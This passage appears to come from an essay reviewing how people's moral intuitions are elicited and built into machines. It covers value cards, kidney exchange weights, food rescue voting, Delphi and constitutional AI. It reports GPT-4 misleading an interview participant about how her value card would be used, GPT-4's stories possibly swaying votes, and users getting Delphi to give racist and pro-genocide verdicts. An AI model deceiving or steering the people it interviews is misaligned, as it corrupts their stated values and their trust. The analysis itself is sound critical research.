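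Forty people started the test and 20 finished it, 17 of them computer science students and three from a philosophy mailing list. The software assigned each person to one prototype at random. Three people used the first, nine the second and eight the third. They then judged seven new scenarios and rated a plain statement of each theory. A good prototype should predict both the judgments and the ratings.

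No prototype was clearly the best. Users found all three acceptably easy to use, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Seakgwa thinks the second is the most promising, because its score predicted agreement with the utilitarian statement (a correlation of 0.80) and none of its correlations had the wrong sign. However, he measured half of those correlations with a statistic that cannot be negative, so their sign could not have been wrong. The prototypes also gave a plausible label to the two moral philosophers in the sample, who both described themselves as some kind of utilitarian. But the prototypes called 12 of the 20 participants utilitarians, so these two labels are weak evidence of accuracy.

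Comparing the two sets of follow-up answers is more informative because it includes all 20 people. Agreement with the utilitarian statement barely correlated with utilitarian answers to the scenarios (−0.04), and the same was true for deontology (0.04). The correlations were higher for egoism (0.44) and divine command theory (0.67). If people's principles don't match their verdicts, no questionnaire can predict both. Seakgwa suggests that most people have no single preferred theory. The scenarios may also have contributed to the mismatch, because only one or two of them tested each theory and nobody had checked beforehand that they worked.

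### Moral Graph Elicitation

Even a correct label, such as "utilitarian", gives little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a frightened teenager. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) therefore ask people about particular situations. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to her for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

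Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses the language model GPT-4 as the interviewer:

1. The participant picks a difficult question that somebody might ask ChatGPT, and says what the chatbot should consider in its answer.
2. GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's own life, or about somebody the participant admires.
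3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a value card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from the value on one card to the value on another. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters.
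5. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The arrows and cards together make up the moral graph.

In one story, a parent moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". She realises that she wanted discipline because it would give her child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can do this better.

The procedure could also be used to decide whether a face search program should send the name of a possible match to the police. The woman who heard about Dillon might produce a card about looking for evidence that the man was somewhere else. A worried parent might produce one about acting quickly when a child is in danger. A third card might balance the two by having the program look for any contrary evidence it can check within minutes, and participants could vote on whether someone who adopted that card had become wiser.

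The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages. If people judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A, then D also gains from the votes for A. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers tried this with 500 people who resembled the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three scenarios: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old son who refuses to do his homework, or someone asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% reached a value card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

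Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own card had ended up in a fair position. People whose first message sounded like a political slogan were as satisfied as everybody else. The researchers also ran two comparison groups of 300 on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short comments. Moral Graph Elicitation got better ratings on every question they compared.

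The 89.1% measures satisfaction, which matters if the public is to accept the result, but it does not show that the cards are accurate. People can feel well described by a flattering horoscope, and nobody asked the participants whether a stranger's card would have suited them just as well. The figure also does not show that a card identifies what caused a person's first reaction, or that it would predict what she thinks about the next case.

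Different participants in the trial often produced similar cards. The software merged these, so some people got a card that it had written for somebody else. When the researchers asked about this, 95% said that the merged card represented them well. Both results could mean that the cards are good or that they are vague. These people may have shared a value, or they may have been willing to accept anything roughly similar.

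Participants also saw cards from all three topics and chose those that would be wise to apply to their own topic. They chose cards from their own topic 38.2% of the time and cards from the other topics 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But a card that suits abortion, homework and riots equally well may give little guidance on any of them. The result is hard to interpret either way because the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own.

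The researchers also wanted to know whether the ranking would favour people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these conversations. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is promising, but it covers only one value on one question.

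Some of the votes may also reflect how well GPT-4 writes, because it writes the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to the model's biases and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing a story in each direction for the same two cards. If readers thought that the parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and just as much wiser by moving back, their votes would be weak evidence about either value.

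### Letting the model choose its next question

A fixed questionnaire has the same questions for everyone, even when an earlier answer has made a later question pointless. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write the next question based on the conversation so far, a method they call generative elicitation. GPT-4 asked open questions in one version and yes-or-no questions in another, and in a third it invented borderline cases for the person to judge.

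They tested it with 388 people on three topics: which articles a person would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one conversation about bread, a question from GPT-4 was about stealing to feed a starving child. The participant approved because it would help a child in need. A later question was about someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed. The participant said no because breaking in would damage the shop. This invented case brought out a concern about damage that a general question about theft might have missed.

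After five minutes of questions, each participant judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 used the conversation to estimate how likely the person was to say yes to each. GPT-4's score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. For example, if it estimated an 80% chance of yes, it scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

The conversations improved GPT-4's predictions about bread compared with having no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than a paragraph in which people described their own views, but on this topic the difference was not statistically significant. Each combination of method and topic had only 20 to 30 participants. People generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

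Participants' written descriptions could conflict with their own judgments. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4, which played invented people with different backgrounds. It imitated human answers well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral topic, so designers still have to ask people for their moral views.

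### Comparing software with human interviewers

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, describe their experiment as the first direct comparison of the quality of answers given to human and AI interviewers. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a person or a language model, and told them which it was. The topic was a time when the student had needed help with academic work. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. They and the model followed the same list of main questions and made up their own follow-ups.

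The human and model interviews lasted about equally long, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, gives averages of 3.8 for the human interviews and 3.5 for the model's. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 41 interviews, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point. The coders also gave the same rating only 53% of the time.

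The chat format probably helped the model, because people need time to think of a question and type it. In a spoken interview, the human interviewers might have asked nearly as many questions as the model. The researchers also revised the model after the first day and discarded its four interviews from that day, in which it repeated questions and in one case produced long irrelevant passages. But the model was very small by current standards, so a larger one might do better. Only students who talked to the model used the skip button, 22 times in all. They may have been less engaged, or they may have found it easier to refuse a machine, which would be an advantage in an interview about a wrongful arrest.

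Other recent work compares the software with a weaker alternative, or reports early impressions. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of respondents said a conversation with a model captured their views much better than a standardised survey did. Those who chose to speak strongly preferred the conversation, while those who typed were more likely to prefer the survey. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of voice interviewers, cites evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to a machine as to a person, particularly about sensitive topics, but says this needs more research.

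None of these comparisons concerns moral judgement, and none of the human interviewers had the long training that micro-phenomenological interviewing requires. The comparisons suggest that a model can collect a lot of relevant text quickly, but they don't show that it can help people describe reactions they don't yet understand.

### Who supplies the words

A fluent model may produce an attractive account of a person's values, which she then accepts as her own. The experiment with the altered survey showed that people can sincerely defend an opinion they never gave, so her acceptance is weak evidence that the account is right.

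A transcript published by Klingefjord and colleagues shows how this can happen. A participant began her answer to the abortion question with "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." When GPT-4 asked about her own life, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and worried, her faith had since matured, and she now thinks about how others would feel. Later, GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She repeated its wording, replying that it made her more confident and "more aligned in my values". Ruth likewise adopted the word "biased" after her interviewer suggested it.

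GPT-4 then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence". It listed feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had never mentioned, and left out her fear, her worry and her concern for others. The software may have matched her with a card it had written for somebody else. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) names the omission of relevant details from summaries as one risk of AI interviewers.

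She did object to the part of the card that said ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs, which she refused to endorse for Muslims or Buddhists. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide its conversations with everybody. This was misleading, since the procedure exists to build a guide that many people share. She finally accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 thanked her and ended the interview without showing her a card that included this limit. People may notice when a card misstates a firm conviction but accept a doubtful description of their feelings, and tacit intuitions are more like feelings than firm convictions.

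### Checking that a card belongs to the person

Researchers could check whether a card describes the person or mostly reflects the model. The studies above have tried some of the possible checks.

| Check | Who has tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out one's own card without being told which it is | None of these studies reports it | Unknown |
| A second interview after a delay | None of these studies reports it | Unknown |
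| Predicting new judgements | Li and colleagues; Seakgwa | Some success with the bread question; little with moral theories |
| Comparing later judgements with those of people whom no model interviewed | Li and colleagues | No visible shift |
| Comparing a model with a human interviewer | Guven and colleagues | No detectable difference in specificity, on a non-moral topic |

People's judgements did not shift on average, which is reassuring. But GPT-4 could still have made some people more tolerant of stealing bread and others less so, with the changes cancelling out. A model could also change the reasons a person gives for her verdicts without changing the verdicts.

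Blind recognition would be cheap to add. A week after the interview, the woman would see five cards about the same arrest, one of them hers and the others from strangers, all in the same style. She would then choose the one that fits her best. Some people would choose correctly by luck:

share who choose correctly = share who recognise their card + (share who do not ÷ 5)

If 60% chose correctly, about 50% would have recognised their cards and another 10% would have guessed right. A result near 20% would mean that the cards could belong to anybody, even if people had been satisfied with them. The week's delay matters because a participant tested on the same day might remember the wording. Even a good result would show only that the card distinguishes her from other people. She could still recognise a card that was wrong about what first moved her.

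A different model or a human should conduct the second interview, without access to the first conversation. The same model might lead her to the same card twice, which would look like stability. People who don't know which cards belong together should then try to match them. The kidney studies found that some change is normal. But if her card changed much more when the interviewer changed than when only time had passed, much of its content would probably have come from the interviewer.

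Prediction is the most demanding of these checks because the card has to be useful for cases the person hasn't discussed. Nearly everybody would object if the police invented evidence, so a model could predict the woman's verdict on that case without any information about her. Researchers should therefore concentrate on arrests about which people disagree, and compare predictions from her card with predictions from a stranger's. If both cards predict her verdicts equally well, hers has captured nothing particular to her.

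## Turning what people report into the design of a machine

Before an engineer can use a value card or an interview transcript, somebody has to decide how it should change what the machine does. In some projects, a person reads what people reported and writes a requirement. In others, the data go almost directly into the machine as weights in a formula, training examples or a reward. The less people interpret the data first, the more the design depends on the data being right, because nobody will notice errors such as a pulse that quickened for a reason unrelated to the moral question.

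### Written requirements

Value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, relies on people to interpret what others report. Designers work out whom a system affects, ask those people what they care about, and examine which technical choices support or obstruct it. They include people who never use the system, such as Mr Hale, who opens his bag for the guards using facial recognition in Ruth's supermarket.

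IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, turns similar ideas into steps a company can follow and document. A team collects the values of the people affected, ranks them, and writes requirements it can trace to the finished product. Because the standard prescribes only a process, two careful teams could follow it and build quite different cameras.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues discussed a version of value sensitive design that another team had proposed for algorithms and applied to Wikipedia's bots. They noted that the designers still interpret what people say and make the trade-offs. This is a serious weakness when a complaint is ambiguous, because a designer can write a precise requirement that addresses the wrong meaning.

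### One camera and three complaints

Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 50,000 people from each of two groups, none of whom is on the watchlist. It wrongly flags 0.01% of group A and 0.05% of group B:

group A: 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5 people

group B: 50,000 × 0.0005 = 25 people

Three people say this is unfair. The first is troubled by the number of errors. The second, the woman who heard about Robert Dillon's arrest, objects that the camera makes more mistakes with one group. The third, Ruth, objects that a machine accuses people and they get no hearing.

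The operator responds by raising the similarity threshold. The camera now wrongly flags one person from group A and five from group B. The first person gets most of what he wanted, because the total has fallen from 30 to 6. But members of group B are still five times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and the six people flagged get no more of a hearing than the 30 did.

The operator could also keep the old threshold for group A and use the stricter one only for group B.

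| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original for everybody | 5 | 25 | 30 | 1 to 5 |
| Stricter for everybody | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 to 5 |
| Original for A, stricter for B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

The second and third rows show that the first two complaints can conflict. Somebody who minds the number of errors should prefer 1 and 5, and somebody who minds the ratio should prefer 5 and 5, although that harms four more people. An interviewer who isn't sure what the woman meant by "unfair" can ask her to choose between these two rows. If she chooses 1 and 5, she may care less about the ratio than she thought, or she may accept some inequality to spare four people.

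Each complaint leads to a different requirement:

| Source of unease | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of errors | The camera wrongly flags at most 10 people in every 100,000 | Scan consenting volunteers who are not on the watchlist and count the alerts |
| The unequal ratio | No group's false alert rate is more than 1.5 times another's, and no group's rate rises to achieve this | Compare the groups' rates, using enough volunteers to distinguish a real gap from chance |
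| Accusation without a hearing | Staff compare the photos before approaching anyone, show the person the match, and listen to the reply before searching or excluding them | Stage some false alerts and watch what staff do |

The second half of the ratio requirement prevents an engineer from satisfying the first half by making the camera worse for group A until it wrongly flags 25 people from each group. Engineers can choose how to meet the requirement. Separate thresholds would require the software to guess which group each passer-by belongs to, and many people would object to that more strongly than to the original inequality. Wanted people from group B would also be more likely to pass unrecognised. Retraining the software might reduce errors for both groups without either problem.

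The ratio is hard to test once errors are rare. If the two groups had equal rates, 30 false alerts would split 25 to 5, or more unevenly, about once in 3,000 tests. Six false alerts would split 5 to 1, or more unevenly, 22% of the time. After raising the threshold, the operator could therefore truthfully report that its test found no statistically significant difference between the groups. To detect the same gap as clearly as before, it would have to scan five times as many people, or 250,000 from each group.

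Ruth's requirement has no number in it, and it applies to correct matches as well as false ones. A banned shoplifter whom the camera recognises may have won an appeal or be collecting a prescription, and the staff won't find out unless they ask. Her complaint would still apply if the software became perfect, because nobody at the door could know that it was right in a particular case.

A camera that met all three requirements still would not weigh moral considerations against each other. In the classification that Misselhorn takes from Moor, it would be an implicit ethical agent, one with values built in. Such an agent is often sufficient. But the written requirements leave out much of what Ruth described. A guard could compare the photos, show Mr Hale the match and hear his answer, but do it so loudly that everybody in the queue turned round.

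### Weights that break ties

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors have an incompatible blood or tissue type. Two patients can swap donors if each patient's donor is compatible with the other patient. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney, but several sets may give the same number. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and two others each have type B blood and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both, and either swap results in two transplants, so maximizing the number of transplants doesn't determine which swap to choose.

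In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used moral weights to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty responses favoured considering age, which the researchers had mentioned as an example, and ten opposed it. Aspects of health that people can partly control, such as drinking, came second, and general health came third. The researchers dropped the less popular features, including whether a patient had dependents.

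Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. Each person judged all 28 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model turned the 8,092 answers into one score per patient type. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

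The algorithm still finds the largest possible number of transplants first. Among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. The researchers thought it would be wrong to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because nobody had told them whether two patients of one type mattered more than three of another.

They ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Without the scores, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. With the scores, the overall rate was the same, but the most favoured patients were matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect was on pairs in which the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB, because there are rarely enough possible matches for all of them. So even when the scores are used only to break ties, they may determine whether an elderly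 heavy drinker with type O blood gets a kidney through the exchange at all.

Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order, and this made very little difference. For breaking ties, the order was nearly all that mattered, though the exact weights would presumably matter more if the algorithm could give up a transplant for the sake of a favoured patient. A designer who needs only an order can ask people fewer and easier questions.

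The scores do not reflect the responses that opposed considering age, because the researchers kept any popular feature that more people favoured than opposed. The scores also do not show why people preferred the patient who rarely drank. Some may have thought that a heavy drinker deserved a kidney less, and others that he would damage the new one. Medical evidence could refute only the second reason. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, partly because people should hear from experts first, for example about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

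### Models that vote for people

The kidney study combined everyone's answers into a single set of scores. Lee and colleagues instead built a separate model for each person and had the models vote. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, an American nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that need it. Staff had been deciding case by case which organisation got each donation, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers attribute this partly to dispatchers' tendency to think of organisations they had used recently.

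Donors, volunteers, staff and people from the receiving organisations each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty, time since the last donation and other features. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the race, sex or age of the people served. They used the answers to train a model of each person's choices. In a later session, each person wrote their own rule by giving points to each feature.

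Finally, 15 participants saw both models without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model trained on their comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written. One of the five kept his rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers to new comparisons and the trained model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers.

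The method also seems to have affected what people cared about. Many said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, while one volunteer called writing a scoring rule "robotic". One staff member prioritised travel time when comparing cases, but poverty and income when writing her rule. She admired the rule but chose the model based on her comparisons, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another participant had favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, but decided while writing the rule that size should not count.

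Designers should therefore start with comparisons if they want intuitions, and ask for a rule if they want principles. Asking for both, as Lee and colleagues did, shows people where the two conflict and lets them resolve the conflicts themselves. But most participants trained their final model after writing the rule, so that model's success may be partly due to the thinking they had done in between.

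When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every eligible organisation. Under a method called the Borda rule, an organisation gets more points the higher it comes in each ranking, and the software adds up the points. Participants chose to weight the votes unequally, on average giving staff 46% of the voting power, receiving organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The software then shows the top 12 organisations to a dispatcher, who makes the decision.

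The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Staff decisions | Voting models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% | not given |
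| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | not given |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% | not given |

This is a large improvement in equality, apparently with no extra driving. However, the simulation included only some of the practical limits that staff faced. For example, an organisation that was open and handled the right type of food might still have had a full fridge that day, and the dispatcher would have known.

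The vote preserved differences between people that a single set of weights would have hidden, but it could not satisfy everybody. One volunteer thought the resulting algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She also wondered whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

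### Examples for training

Delphi predicts whether people would approve of an action. Its designers trained a language model on short descriptions of situations and people's judgements of them, without giving it a list of features.

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi to the public in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and it later required users to accept terms. Some errors were merely odd. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

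The journal paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), followed more than three years later. It reports that Delphi matched people's labels 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when given no examples. Delphi also handled small changes in wording well, classing killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

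The 92.8% needs some qualification. The test merged "good" with "up to the individual", so Delphi only had to separate bad actions from all others. The test situations also came from the same collection as Delphi's training examples, and GPT-4 had not trained on that collection. Much newer models would probably narrow the gap.

The 1.7 million judgements also came from fewer than 1.7 million separate acts of judging, because the researchers combined existing datasets and added reworded versions of the examples. For instance, if somebody had written that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, software produced the opposite statement and labelled it as false. This seems a reasonable way to teach a model about wording, but it adds no new moral opinions. The model may not have needed so many examples, since it reached 86.9% accuracy with a thousandth of the training data.

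Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by inserting 213 descriptions of people into 38 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements, most often when they were about poor or homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Some of the errors may therefore describe the world as it is, where homeless people often cannot exercise their rights. Delphi's training examples came mainly from educated white Americans, and its answer that eating with the left hand is normal in India would surprise many people there.

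The researchers tried two repairs. For Delphi+, they took about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the public website, many about race or gender, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections cut the share of rights statements that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second repair breaks a situation into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten written rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the overall judgement with the fewest contradictions. With "genocide if it creates jobs", the rule against killing can then outweigh Delphi's favourable verdict on creating jobs. This repair raised accuracy by 3.7 points on questions designed to make Delphi fail, but lowered it by 2 points on ordinary ones.

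A designer can inspect the second system to see which rule or verdict produced an answer. But neither repair recovers information missing from a label, such as which feature of the situation prompted the label or whether the person hesitated.

### Written principles for a language model

Companies can also train chatbots using written principles. In constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle, and revises it. The company trains the model on the revisions. The model then judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and these comparisons serve as a reward in further training.

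Anthropic wrote the first principles itself. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals through Pol.is. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's. The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

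This takes far less data than Delphi did, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. But the procedure favoured statements that appealed to different groups of voters, so contested ones dropped out. Short statements with wide appeal also tend to be vague. Nearly everybody at the railway station could vote for "the AI should treat all groups fairly", but a model trained on that sentence would still have to choose whether to flag 1 and 5 people or 5 and 5. Its choice would depend on what it had learned about the word "fairly" from other text, and the voters had not discussed what the word meant.

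### How well language models match people who disagree

Designers could skip much of this work if language models already judged as people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 1,618 dilemmas from an internet forum where people describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had posted an average of 32 verdicts on each dilemma, with reasons. The researchers asked each of ten models for the same number of verdicts, then compared the shares of people's and models' verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. If 70% of people and 95% of a model's answers approved, the gap was 0.25.

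That was in fact the average gap for the best single models, which came from OpenAI. Taking answers from several companies' models in turn reduced it to 0.22. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed and worse as opinion divided, with a gap of about 0.34 for OpenAI's models on the most divided dilemmas.

The last figure, 0.34, is large given that the gap cannot exceed 0.5 when people are evenly split. It means that where half the people approved and half did not, a model typically gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Chance explains some of the gap, since two random samples of 32 verdicts from an evenly divided public would differ by about 0.10 on average. The people also judged the original posts, whereas the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to stop them recognising posts from their training.

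The models' reasons were narrower too. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most-cited values made up 81.6% of everything they cited, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. The values themselves were mostly the same, so the models were missing the less common considerations, such as convenience or a child's welfare.

The tests used models such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the exact gaps are out of date, but greater ability will not necessarily close them. Companies train a chatbot to give a good answer, and repeating that answer 32 times does not reproduce the disagreement among people. The researchers improved the match with human judgements by 64%, on their own measure, by recording which values people cite on each topic and telling the model to reason from a sample of them. A designer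 who uses this method still has to ask people for their reasons, and has to ask again for each new topic.

### A driver's pulse as a reward

All of these designs start from something people said, wrote or chose. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) instead used data from a sensor on the finger. When a person is frightened, the body moves blood away from the skin towards the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse in the fingertip gets weaker. The sensor recorded the pulse of four licensed drivers while each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from what the driver could see. It predicted a weak pulse, and so a frightened driver, when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

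They then used the prediction to train a program to drive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Here the reward had two parts:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal. The designer chooses λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose taking a bend fast earns 0.9 for the task and 0.2 for the pulse, and taking it slowly earns 0.3 and 0.9. If λ is 1, the fast bend scores 0.9 and the slow one 0.3. If λ is 0.25, the fast bend scores about 0.38 and the slow one 0.75. The two score the same when λ is about 0.54.

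With λ at 0.25, the program learned faster than with the task reward alone, and in training it drove for longer before hitting something. The pulse helped because it weakens before a crash, which warned the program early enough for it to learn what to avoid. A simpler reward for keeping away from walls did not work as well, which suggests that the network was also responding to other dangers, such as turning sharply at speed. When λ was very low, the car hardly moved, because staying still avoided anything frightening.

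The reported results come from a network trained on one driver, though the researchers say the others gave similar results. They do not present the work as machine ethics, and the drivers were afraid of crashing, not of doing wrong. Still, it is the clearest example of a bodily reaction going into a machine without anybody putting it into words. It also shows a limit of such machines, because the network learned which scenes go with a weak pulse but had no information about what the driver feared or whether the fear was justified.

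These losses would be severe for moral reactions. People can object to unfair treatment of a stranger without any rise in skin conductance, so a machine rewarded for keeping people's bodies calm might ignore unfairness to others. It could also learn prejudice. If a guard's pulse weakens whenever a young black man walks in, a camera trained on that signal would flag young black men, and reviewers would find no written statement of the prejudice in the training data to challenge. It is safer to use bodily signals to prompt questions, for example by having an interviewer ask the guard what he just noticed.

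### Handing undecided cases to a person

A designer can use people's indecision to mark the cases that a machine should not decide alone. This requires an "I can't decide" option when collecting judgements, and a rule for using the answers.

In a hypothetical example, a care system has to choose whether to alert the relatives of an elderly man who lives alone. 100 people judge four situations, and the designer lets the system act on its own in a situation only if at least 80 of them chose the same action for it.

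| Situation | Alert them | Don't | Can't decide | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loud thud, then no movement for 20 minutes | 93 | 2 | 5 | Alerts the relatives |
| No movement for two hours, and he has asked it not to bother them | 46 | 44 | 10 | Hands over |
| No movement for two hours behind a closed bedroom door | 50 | 5 | 45 | Hands over |
| Sitting still for 20 minutes with the television on | 3 | 92 | 5 | Nothing |

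The third row shows why the undecided answers should count. If the designer discarded them, 50 of the remaining 55 people, or 91%, would favour an alert, and the system would send one. But only half of all 100 people favour it. Forcing the 45 undecided people to choose would be no better, since the result would depend on how they guessed.

For situations that nobody has judged, a model can predict how the 100 people would have divided, including how many would have been undecided, and the system then applies the same rule to the prediction. A system that instead handed over decisions only when a language model's own answers varied would miss many disputed cases, because the models that Russo and colleagues tested often kept giving the same verdict where people were evenly split.

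The second and third rows need different kinds of help. With the closed door, people are undecided because they don't know whether the man is asleep, and a nurse at a call centre can phone him to find out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews about kidney allocation in which six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. When the man has asked the system not to bother his relatives, a call may settle whether he is well, but if he doesn't answer, the nurse faces the same conflict between his safety and his wishes. She has no special insight into that conflict, but she can take responsibility for the choice and explain it to him or his family afterwards.

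People seem to want human oversight of AI in these decisions. Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed in the kidney study recommended using AI cautiously and with significant human oversight, although 13 thought AI could be useful. Nearly all participants in the food project were glad that a dispatcher made the final decision. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies.

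The designer has to consider the nurses' workload when choosing the limit. If a service looks after 1,000 homes and hands over one case per home every ten days, the nurses get 100 cases a day. At five minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours, about one nurse's shift. A stricter limit that produced one case per home every day would require ten nurses. If the service hired only one, she would soon approve every case without reviewing it.

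The design of the nurse's screen matters for the same reason. If it shows a recommended action and a button to confirm it, she will probably press the button. The food project's screen shows how each group of stakeholders ranked an organisation, so the dispatcher can see that volunteers and staff disagree. A care system could show that 46 people would alert the relatives and 44 would not, and give each side's most common reason.

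The system also needs a default for the minutes before anybody answers. Sending no alert is the obvious choice when the man is probably asleep, but not when he may have had a stroke. The designer should ask the same 100 people what the default should be, because those who could not decide whether to alert the relatives may be quite sure how long he can safely wait.

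## Deciding which intuitions should guide a machine

A carefully measured moral intuition may still be a prejudice. A survey can show what people approve of, but not whether they are right to approve of it. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". To decide what a machine should do, a designer needs a moral premise as well as data, such as that a public camera should operate in whatever way most people accept. Designers can easily overlook that premise because it sounds democratic.

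Suppose a town surveys 1,000 residents about a station camera that wrongly flags people from group B five times as often as people from group A. Of the 800 residents in group A, 640 are comfortable with it. Of the 200 in group B, only 60 are. The town can truthfully report that 70% of residents are comfortable, but 640 of those 700 people are in group A, which faces the lower risk. Surveying 100,000 people would make the figure more precise, but the camera would still wrongly flag people from group B more often.

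Real studies have also found majorities that look prejudiced. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, describe a study in which people chose which of two infants to save when there were resources for only one. Participants always favoured an infant without a disability over one with a disability, even when the disability was mild.

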